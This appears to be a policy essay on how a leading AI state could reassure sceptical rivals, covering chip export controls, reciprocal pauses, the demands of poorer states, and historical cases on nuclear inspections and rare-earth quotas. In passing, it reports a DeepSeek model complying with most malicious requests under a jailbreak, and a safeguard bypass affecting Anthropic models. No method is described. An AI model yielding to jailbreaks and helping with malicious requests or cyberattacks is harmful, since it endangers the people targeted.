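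Rosato's point about institutions is a fair warning about independent AI thresholds, since a powerful state could overrule the experts whenever it liked. But his argument is mainly about confidence, and a sceptical state can join a licensing scheme without being confident of the leader's motives. The rarity of serious restraint gives a leading state reason to expect few imitators, but it also makes any real instance stronger evidence. Glaser and Kydd, who developed much of the hopeful theory, were among four scholars who replied to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

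Yoder takes a middle position, arguing that reassurance is harder than threatening but sometimes possible. One obstacle is that even a hostile rising state behaves well while others can still punish it. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have done the same to protect its economic growth. AI may soon make the United States the rising state, so others have reason to discount its good behaviour now.

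Another obstacle is that a state can disguise which issue drives its conduct. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which might reflect national identity, a wish for natural resources or a plan to control trade routes. Chip rules are similarly ambiguous. Washington can explain a rule as a measure against smuggling or against the Chinese army, and a country that mainly wants access to AI cannot tell which purpose will shape the next one.

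Sceptical states can reduce the incentive to send false signals. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which a declining state practises limited containment of a rising one. Because the rising state faces some opposition however it behaves, it gains less by pretending to be friendly, and its cooperation becomes more believable. In AI, a government could sign an agreement while still building its own computing capacity and buying from more than one supplier, so a deceiver would gain less by winning its trust.

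### How much proof an uncertain rival needs

The most pessimistic conclusions in Patell and Guest apply to a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would use it. Real governments are probably much less certain. They may doubt that AI can give any country such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would want to use it to destroy them.

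The overall risk is the product of the probabilities of the three steps, so a rival that gave each step an even chance would see a 12.5 per cent risk of being trampled. If it would go to war at any risk above 10 per cent, as in the example above, it would attack. If American restraint lowered its estimate of the last step from 50 per cent to 35, the overall risk would fall to just under 9 per cent. The rival would then hold back, even though it still saw more than a one-in-three chance that a dominant United States would turn on it.

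The reassurance may not have to last forever either. A rival might expect to catch up in AI or find another source of strength, and so need protection only until then. This would make the type shift problem less serious, because fewer elections would take place in that time.

### The argument for keeping the lead

Many Americans object to self-binding because it might cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Some of them care a great deal about AI safety and believe it requires an American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes this case with two imagined futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through mass queries (distillation). By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the other, Washington does nothing, Chinese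 models trail by only a few months, and Beijing uses them for repression and cyberattacks.

Anthropic argues that a close race would lead companies on both sides to release models sooner, with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers take less care with safety. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

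These figures support the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. They do not show that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. Events since May give some reason to doubt that a longer lead would have this effect. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, but two days later President Trump rejected the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Trump wanted to keep the lead the United States already had over China, gave this as a reason not to slow down, and said "whoever wins with AI wins".

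David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argues for keeping the lead mainly on grounds of power. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that computing power was China's main weakness in AI. He cited estimates that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025, and Feith warned that the American advantage would last only if policy preserved it.

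He also denied that strict export controls were inconsistent with light regulation at home, noting that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. Combining the two is a coherent policy for winning a contest, but it also makes sceptical states doubt the safety argument.

Others close to the administration have also prioritised keeping the lead. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could lose the country its lead, which he put at only six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that companies worried about their own technology could stop and that nobody needed to force them, though he favoured talks with China about avoiding shared risks, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*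 (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Signals are much harder to read when a leading state believes that safety depends on its lead. In the invented example of a cap on a state's own laboratories, a sincere state gained 15 overall and accepted. If it also expected a careless rival to catch up and cause harm worth 20, it would lose 5 overall and refuse, just as a protectionist would. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of bad motives when the leading state has good grounds to fear its rival's laboratories.

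### Restraint that others must match

A leading state can lower the cost of restraint by making it conditional on what its rivals do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time a leader has if it stops and its rival does not. The rival advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, there is less and less left to learn, so the rival takes longer to catch up than the size of the gap suggests. If *u* is the ratio of progress from learning to progress from own research at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

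(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If the rival gets four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, *u* is 4 and the factor is about 2. A leader six months ahead could then stop for roughly a year before losing its lead.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates how much the rival must be learning from the leader for both to hold. Nobody has measured how much a rival actually learns this way. If it relies mostly on its own research, the leader has little more than its original six months. Having fewer chips also slows a rival. In the model, a rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so Feith's controls would give a leader more time for restraint, if it chose restraint.

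A pause removes the danger of being overtaken as long as both countries comply. In Gan's example, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating undetected is worth 3.2 to the cheat. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1. Cheating has no expected advantage once inspectors have about a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5.

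Inspectors have to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A country that cheated at the start could reach the leader's level in 12 months, but two years later it could do so in less than six. Faster detection costs more, and in the example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start.

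Reciprocity weakens a signal because it reduces the leading state's sacrifice. A freeze that both countries observe keeps the leader in front, and a protectionist might welcome that. If matching limits cut the cost of the cap from 40 to 20, a protectionist would accept it in return for cooperation worth 30. A mutual freeze is stronger evidence of the leader's motives when the leader expects to pull further ahead. An American government that hoped to extend its lead from several months to two years would give up that gain by agreeing to a freeze.

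The leader could keep some of the signal by making a limited first move. It could halt its largest training runs for three months, admit inspectors and announce that it would resume unless its rival did the same. Under Gan's assumptions, the leader would stay ahead throughout, but a shorter lead would leave it less time for any later pause. This loss is small enough for a sincere state to risk and may be large enough to deter a protectionist. The move would prove little to a firm sceptic, who would want to see larger steps follow.

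Published designs for agreements also build up gradually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China start with secure communication channels and voluntary transparency, then move to verified limits. The early steps would demand little of either state, so strong evidence of motive would come late. Some of the designs that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses would demand much more. Signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A state seeking dominance would be very unlikely to give its main rival that power, but a sincere one might also hesitate if it thought the rival would use the key for blackmail.

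Governments have agreed to much less so far. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge is reciprocal, but without a way to check it, either leader could make it whatever his motives. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same week.

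### Restraint in the leader's own interest

Self-binding may also be worthwhile for the leader, even if the sceptics gain from it. Patell and Guest reject the complaint that reassuring adversaries concedes too much. They want the United States to show restraint because a war with a major rival would be terrible for Americans, even if they won. A frightened rival might also develop AI more recklessly to keep up. During the Cold War, Washington at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory over the Soviet Union, and did so for its own safety.

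The leader has a similar reason to slow down in Gan's model. In his scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27 per cent if both pause. On these figures, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause without any agreement. But the figures come from a scenario and depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when one country reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country carries on until it gets there too, the risk is still 79 per cent even when both pause for two years.

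Restraint that serves a government's own interests can be easier to defend at home but less convincing as a signal to other states. An aggressive government would want to avoid a preventive war as much as a peaceful government would, so restraint that mainly prevents war reveals little about motive. Limits that mainly prevent accidents reveal more, because a government that doesn't believe accidents are a danger has no reason to accept them.

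## What states behind the frontier ask for

In their official statements, governments outside the lead ask for equal rules, a say in writing those rules, and access to the technology. They seldom ask the United States or China to prove their good intentions. Safety is often not their first concern either. The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the skills, computers and institutions it needs to build and regulate AI itself.

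A leading state could therefore convince everyone that it cares about safety and still get few states to sign. It may not need to convince them at all, depending on what they want in return.

### China: equal rules and fewer barriers

China's demands have changed little since 2023. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries. It said every country had an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a description that fits American export controls without naming them.

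The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) called on governments to remove technology barriers and use the UN as the main channel for negotiation. On safety, it proposed rules graded by risk, a shared system for testing models, and platforms for recognising other countries' safety assessments. In a July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) again asked for rules based on consensus. He wanted AI kept under human control, but opposed stretching the concept of national security and placing one country's security above that of others.

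If the United States put its own laboratories under the limits it wants for Chinese ones, it would meet the demand for equal rules but might not meet the demand for an equal right to develop AI. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If both countries agreed to add no more, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage, and China could fairly call the rule equal only in form. If both instead accepted China's present total as a ceiling, the United States would have to switch off four-fifths of its own, which no American government is likely to accept.

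The other measures fit China's requests less well. Beijing does not ask for foreign inspectors in American laboratories in any of these three texts, and doing so would invite Washington to ask for the same in China. An independent body would mean the United States no longer set the thresholds, but Beijing wants decisions made by consensus, which would give it a veto that an independent body would not. A sunset clause would force Washington to justify each barrier again, but China wants the barriers removed now. Sharing technology would please Beijing most if it meant unrestricted chip sales, which Washington is least willing to allow.

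### India and the middle powers: access without dependence

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its closing declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and easier to obtain, and of respecting national sovereignty. On security, they mentioned "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks.

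The New Delhi text was not binding, and its signatories only took note of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. The United States and Britain both endorsed it, although they had refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit a year earlier, as the German research institute GIGA (2025) recorded. Because endorsing the New Delhi text committed governments to nothing, it is little evidence of what Washington or Beijing would concede.

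Many middle powers want more than they could get every country to sign. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, backed each country's right to set its own AI policy and build its own technology, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*. US pressure has given India reason to settle for less. In 2025 Washington threatened India with 50 per cent tariffs and pressed it to give up digital service taxes and rules on keeping data in the country, according to Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay critical of both governments and technology companies.

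An Indian response to the AI Diffusion Rule shows what a friendly sceptic might accept. Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, called the earlier American controls on China understandable. But he objected to a rule that restricted about 150 countries, including India, a partner of the United States in the Quad security group. He wanted Washington to base any restriction on evidence that a country was passing chips on to others, and suggested that it offer computing infrastructure in return for cooperation on AI safety. He did not ask Washington to prove its motives.

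Since dropping that rule, the United States has negotiated with countries one at a time. Bauerle Danzman (2026) reports in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the United Arab Emirates secured 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and that Saudi Arabia got a similar arrangement as part of a $600 billion investment package. South Korea, which had preferential treatment under the old rule, now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres.

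Benefit-sharing would help these countries most as a standing entitlement they did not have to renegotiate. Independent thresholds would also help, because Washington could no longer move a country into a less favoured category on its own. An expiry date would have been useful in the broad rule Shekhar criticised, because American officials would have had to explain periodically why India still belonged on the list. Limits on American laboratories matter mainly to the few middle powers that hope to train frontier models themselves.

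### Poorer states: capacity and a voice

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. In that statement, the Group of 77 (2026) described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for technology transfer, money for computing infrastructure, and help for universities and regulators that went beyond isolated training courses. It also wanted "policy space", meaning freedom for its members to set their own rules, and called the UN the most legitimate place to negotiate.

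The bloc endorsed safety, transparency and human oversight, but said these principles had to come with practical support. It proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology.

Others in Geneva made similar requests. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies could not decide the governance of AI alone. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening session that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025. He promised to submit plans for a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable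 computing power, according to the UN transcript, *Setting the Scene*.

African participants at an earlier meeting called inclusion "existential" and rejected passive dependency, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In a submission focused on Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance asked for red lines grounded in human rights and a fund to build computing power in the global South, especially in fragile states.

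Benefit-sharing would meet only part of these requests if it were limited to access to finished systems. The meeting's co-chairs concluded that countries needed to build "capacity, not access alone", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A ministry that rents an American model can improve its services without learning how to build or regulate one.

Thresholds set by independent experts would meet poorer states' demand for a voice only if those states helped choose the experts. The Group of 77 wants member states at the centre of the process. A panel that took no direction from any government might be a strong signal from Washington but still leave Kenya or Bolivia without a say. Inspections of American laboratories would do even less for such countries directly, though their people would also benefit if global risk fell.

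China has tried to meet some of these demands. In July, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, had signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system, and centres for applying AI with six regional and other groupings, including the African Union. None of these offers would narrow China's lead over the recipients by much. The training comes to 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and the Group of 77 wants help that goes beyond training courses.

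Some groups in the global South see the two leading states as a joint problem. In July CIPESA (2026), an African digital-rights organisation, published a civil society statement that blamed a handful of American and Chinese corporations for "neocolonial" patterns in AI development.

### When Washington sold an exception

Doubters who do discuss American motives often cite Nvidia's chips, but their case starts with events before any sale. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of export controls, traces the policy to researchers who wanted to keep powerful AI away from anyone who might misuse it. By this account, the concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, which shows how a general safety argument can end up serving one country's strategy.

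Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits. Washington blocked its export in April 2025. In August the Trump administration let sales resume if Nvidia and its rival AMD gave the Treasury 15 per cent of the revenue from such chips. Trump had first asked for 20 per cent, Bauerle Danzman notes. In December the administration agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and in January 2026 it replaced its presumption against such exports with case-by-case review. Nvidia sent the H200s through the United States so the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

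If Nvidia's H20 chip could help the Chinese army, it could still do so after Nvidia paid the US Treasury a fee to sell it. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) therefore called the choice "all-in or all-out", meaning that a government that considers the risk unacceptable should block every sale.

A sceptic can also work out roughly what the government thought the risk was worth. Let D be the harm that it expects from a shipment, B the other benefits of allowing it, such as keeping Chinese developers reliant on American chips, and F the fee. If the government bans the chip without a fee and allows it with one, then

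B < D < B + F

The harm from selling the chips exceeds the other benefits by less than the fee. For every $10,000 of H20s sold, the government would have accepted the remaining danger for $1,500 or less, which is hard to reconcile with a warning that the chips threaten the country's safety.

The calculation holds only if nothing but the fee changed between April and August 2025. China had also restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals that American industry needs, so the benefit of a deal may have risen. Officials may also have decided that the H20, which was not a cutting-edge chip, posed little danger. Either explanation reflects better on the government than lifting the control just for the fee. But if the H20 was harmless, the government had no security reason to charge for it. Other countries will also expect Washington to trade away the next control if it traded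 this one for minerals.

The chip fee differs from a pollution tax, though defenders could compare the two, since governments tax carbon emissions without admitting that the emissions are harmless. A pollution tax reduces the quantity of something that does a little damage per unit, and economists would set it to match that damage, whereas Trump and Nvidia's chief executive haggled over the chip fee. If the fear is of a military defeat or an AI catastrophe, no payment to the Treasury would make up for it.

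The sums were also small. Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 after selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A quarter of that, $600 million, is less than a thousandth of what four American companies planned to spend on AI that year.

The deals are weaker evidence of how seriously Washington takes AI safety than of how seriously it takes export controls. It had justified the controls mainly by China's military build-up, so officials who would sell an exception might still fear losing control of AI. The deals did weaken Washington's position with allies that had lost sales by following its policy. Nearly 30 per cent of sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, go to Chinese customers, and Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up business for a restriction that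 Washington itself undermines.

### Whether a fair rule needs a sincere author

Two children can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses first, even if the cutter is greedy. Sceptical states can apply the same reasoning to AI. They ask that the United States live under any limit it proposes, that other countries help set the threshold, and that those countries receive firm rights to the technology in return. By accepting these terms, even an American president who privately wanted dominance would give up the means of achieving it.

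This approach has practical advantages over looking for sincerity. Diplomats can read a treaty without having to guess at the motives of a president, who will eventually leave office. Governments that disagree about American motives can still sign the same text. Poorer countries also don't have to go without useful technology while they wait for proof of sincerity that may never come. Patell and Guest's penalties are based on the same idea.

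The argument for giving up a national AI programme in return for access holds only as long as the leading state keeps to the terms. The country that gives up its programme takes the loss early and receives the benefits over many years, during which the leading state can back out.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a country loses 20 by dropping its own programme and gains 6 for each year of access to a leading state's AI. Access is certain for the first year. Each year after that, a sincere leader has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing it, for instance after an election, and a protectionist leader has a 50 per cent chance. Access would last ten years on average under the sincere leader and two under the protectionist.

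| Leader | Expected years of access | Gain from access | Net result for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 10 | 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Protectionist | 2 | 12 | 12 − 20 = −8 |

The two leaders offer the same terms, but the country should accept them only from the first, because a leader's motive helps predict how long the terms will last. The country doesn't need to be sure of that motive. The possible gain from signing is five times the possible loss, so the country can expect to gain if it thinks the chance that the leader is sincere is more than one in six.

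Better terms can reduce even that requirement. If the leader had to pay more than 8 in compensation for withdrawing access, the country would gain overall under either leader. The leader would have to place that sum in escrow beforehand.

### The record on lasting terms

American policy on chips and AI models gives other countries little reason to assume that the United States is unlikely to withdraw access. The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, after allies had spent months preparing. It banned the H20 chip and allowed it again within four months. In June 2026 it cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. When Nvidia stopped shipping the H200, its interim chief executive did not say why or whether the halt would be permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

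When officials decide export applications case by case, the result depends on what they want at the time, even while the terms stay in force. An exporter or foreign buyer cannot simply check whether it qualifies, as it could under a fixed rule. Bauerle Danzman argues that every export has become a negotiation, in which companies close to the administration can expect better treatment.

China responded to Nvidia's H200 chip as a buyer would if it expected supplies to stop. American officials had licensed more customers by July, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August, only after Beijing had issued its own import licences. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).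 Beijing has called for the removal of technology barriers since 2025, and it was reluctant to depend on a seller that could cut it off again. It also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, so fear of a cut-off is only part of the explanation.

Smaller states have reason to discount Chinese promises too. Beijing's restrictions on rare earths showed that it will use other countries' dependence against them in a dispute. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides (*Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). A country that built its public services on Chinese models would find it harder to exercise that right.

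Poorer states ask for capacity as well as access partly because access can be withdrawn. A supplier can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot take back what engineers have learned and would struggle to recover chips in another country's data centre.

Countries can also protect themselves by dealing with more than one supplier. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests compute coalitions, in which interested countries would pool resources. Kazakhstan has taken a simpler route. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, and in July it became a founding member of China's new AI organisation.

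## The same limits and inspections for domestic laboratories

A state that wanted limits on AI only to hold others back would have a lot to lose by following them itself. Leading states have faced this choice before. In 1967 the United States offered to let international inspectors into its own civilian nuclear plants, and in 2014 China lost a trade case partly because it had limited exports without matching limits at home.

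### Johnson's offer to open American nuclear plants

The draft Non-Proliferation Treaty required only countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their civilian nuclear activities. Japan, West Germany and other industrial countries feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets while American competitors worked undisturbed. By late 1967 these fears had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

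On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement* (Carter, 1978) quotes Johnson as including privately owned power reactors and the plants that made and reprocessed their fuel.

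The exception covered the weapons programme, the basis of American nuclear dominance. The United States also drew up the list of eligible plants. It could remove a plant that took on national security work, and it could move nuclear material from listed plants to unlisted ones. The IAEA chose which listed plants to inspect and used the same procedures there as in other countries.

The agreement took effect on 9 December 1980, 13 years after the offer. The United States listed more than 200 plants, and the IAEA began with two power reactors and one fuel factory. By about 2016 it had carried out more than 700 inspections, but at only about 20 of roughly 300 eligible plants, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reports that the IAEA inspected 12 of the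 more than 250 listed plants that the commission had licensed.

Money was the main reason for the small number. The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear states together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's inspection budget. Australia proposed full inspections only for plants that had advanced designs or mattered for international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had objected to the original arrangement, supported the proposal.

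Inspections would also have revealed little. The treaty let the United States make nuclear weapons, so checking that one power station had not supplied material for them gave other countries almost no protection. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, argues that inspections would have indisputable value if the nuclear powers agreed to stop producing material for weapons. Likewise, inspectors in American AI laboratories would have something worth checking only if the laboratories were under a real limit.

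### Whether the offer moved the doubters

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the two offers "instrumental" in winning over important industrial countries, and cites public statements by West Germany and Japan. A secret history by the American arms control agency, released by the State Department in 2018, records a more mixed response. West German foreign minister Willy Brandt called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". But four days after the speech, West Germany's ambassador to NATO asked for further assurances, including that inspections be reciprocal and non-discriminatory. Italy's president had welcomed the offer at once, but the country's representative still had reservations about every draft under discussion. Japan was "not entirely satisfied" and wanted a review of the whole inspection system.

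These reactions don't clearly show what effect the offer had. Allied diplomats had known about it since at least September, and by December the Europeans were arguing mainly about how much of the inspection work their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, could keep. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, soon after Brandt became chancellor. His predecessor, Kurt Kiesinger, had sent Johnson a cordial letter about the offer but never approved the treaty, according to the National Security Archive. The change of chancellor therefore probably mattered more than the offer.

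Canada provides the best evidence that the offer helped. In September 1967 its representative said Canada would reconsider its objection to discriminatory inspections if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept inspections of their own peaceful nuclear activities. Canada set this condition before Johnson's speech, so it is less likely to have been mere politeness than the compliments that followed.

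The offer did not win over countries with broader complaints. American diplomats told India that the offer should settle any fear of commercial discrimination. But the head of India's atomic energy commission objected that the treaty let the nuclear powers build up their arsenals while denying others full use of the technology. In April 1968, an Indian cabinet committee decided not to sign. A Brazilian ambassador said his country's security council did not want to accept a technological freeze for 25 years. Romania asked for controls on the nuclear powers too, and American officials replied that the Soviet Union would never agree.

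Johnson's offer addressed the commercial complaint by making American companies share the burden of inspection. It did little for countries that objected to unequal rights, because the United States could have made the same offer even if it was determined to keep its nuclear superiority. In 2013, some governments were still asking for more inspections in the nuclear states. Hibbs doubted that granting them would win much support for other arms control measures, since most countries without nuclear weapons cared more about disarmament.

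A similar offer on AI would demand more of the United States, because inspectors would enter the commercial laboratories on which its lead in AI depends. Johnson's offer excluded the weapons plants that gave the country its nuclear superiority.

### How trade law tests an export limit

Trade law has a test for whether an export limit serves its stated purpose. Article XX(g) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a country restrict exports to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, but only "in conjunction with restrictions on domestic production or consumption".

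China relied on this clause to defend its export quotas on rare earths, a group of 17 minerals used in products such as smartphones and flat screens. China produced more than 95 per cent of the world's supply in 2010 and had limited exports to a little over 30,000 tons a year. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

In March 2014, a WTO panel ruled against China in a dispute over rare earth exports. *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, published by the American Society of International Law, explains that a key difficulty for China was that domestic producers faced no restriction corresponding to its export quotas. The panel found that the quotas reserved a minimum supply for Chinese manufacturers, and that China could have limited domestic consumption instead. China also taxed rare earth exports but did not use Article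 XX(g) to defend the taxes, apparently because it had no matching restriction at home, according to *China–Rare Earths*. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's ruling for slightly different reasons, Mondaq reports.

The panel examined the design of the rules to decide whether the measures were "really about conservation", so it did not need to know what Chinese officials privately wanted. Mining rare earths does cause serious pollution, with toxic acids and often radioactive waste, but that danger did not excuse limits that favoured Chinese companies.

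Article XX(g) does not apply to computer chips, which are not a natural resource. But sceptical states can use the same reasoning to check whether an American rule on AI limits American laboratories at all for the reason it gives for limiting foreigners.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, would have failed this test. It let buyers in 18 close allies import advanced chips without a national cap and kept an almost complete ban on sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries were each capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, although approved companies could build more there.

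The rule set no cap for the United States, and it required American cloud companies with the broadest approval to keep at least half of their AI computing power there.

The rule left American laboratories free to train whatever they liked. Its defenders could say that chips are safer in the United States, where officials can supervise them. Winter-Levy heard supporters of such controls argue, on safety grounds, that American companies or regulators could use the country's lead to take precautions as AI became more powerful, but the rule did not require them to take any.

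An identical cap at home would have been an implausibly large sacrifice, since one American company, xAI, already had about 100,000 such chips in a single cluster. Limiting the size of training runs, or requiring tests of the largest models, would have been a more realistic match.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic had a similar flaw. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that officials acted because of a possible way to bypass the safeguards that kept two of the company's models from helping with cyberattacks. An American criminal could have exploited the same weakness, but the order barred only foreigners. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough.

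### What laboratories must do at home

American export controls are much stricter than the federal rules for American laboratories. Shipping a controlled chip without the required licence breaks federal law, but a company needs no federal licence to train the world's most powerful model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a 30-day review of cyber risks before release, but the review is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

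| Rules | What a laboratory or exporter must do | Who can check or enforce |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for laboratories | Nothing before release; the cyber review is voluntary | Federal reviewers, if the company takes part |
| California's SB 53 | Disclose its safety practices and report serious incidents | State bodies can verify companies' claims |
| EU AI Act, for the riskiest general-purpose models | Assess risks, test models against attack and report incidents | EU officials, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
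| Chinese rules for public AI services | Pass a security assessment and file the model before release | The Cyberspace Administration can fine or suspend providers |
| US export controls | Obtain a licence before shipping controlled chips to restricted buyers | The Commerce Department can refuse |

American states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies can verify what they say. New York's law takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in May. These laws show that some American politicians will regulate companies in their own states, but California cannot promise other countries anything on Washington's behalf.

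China imposes the strictest check before release. Companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025, and Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that this disproves the claim that China races ahead without rules. But the check applies only to services for the public, and it enforces political censorship as well as safety. A laboratory could train a much more powerful model for internal use without undergoing the check. The rules therefore show that Beijing is willing to control its companies, but not that it would give up any AI capability.

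EU law also covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. These companies must comply whether or not the US government supports the requirements, so their compliance is no evidence of the government's motives.

None of these laboratory rules caps the computing power a company may use for training. Neither leading state has yet accepted a domestic limit that would clearly reduce its lead.

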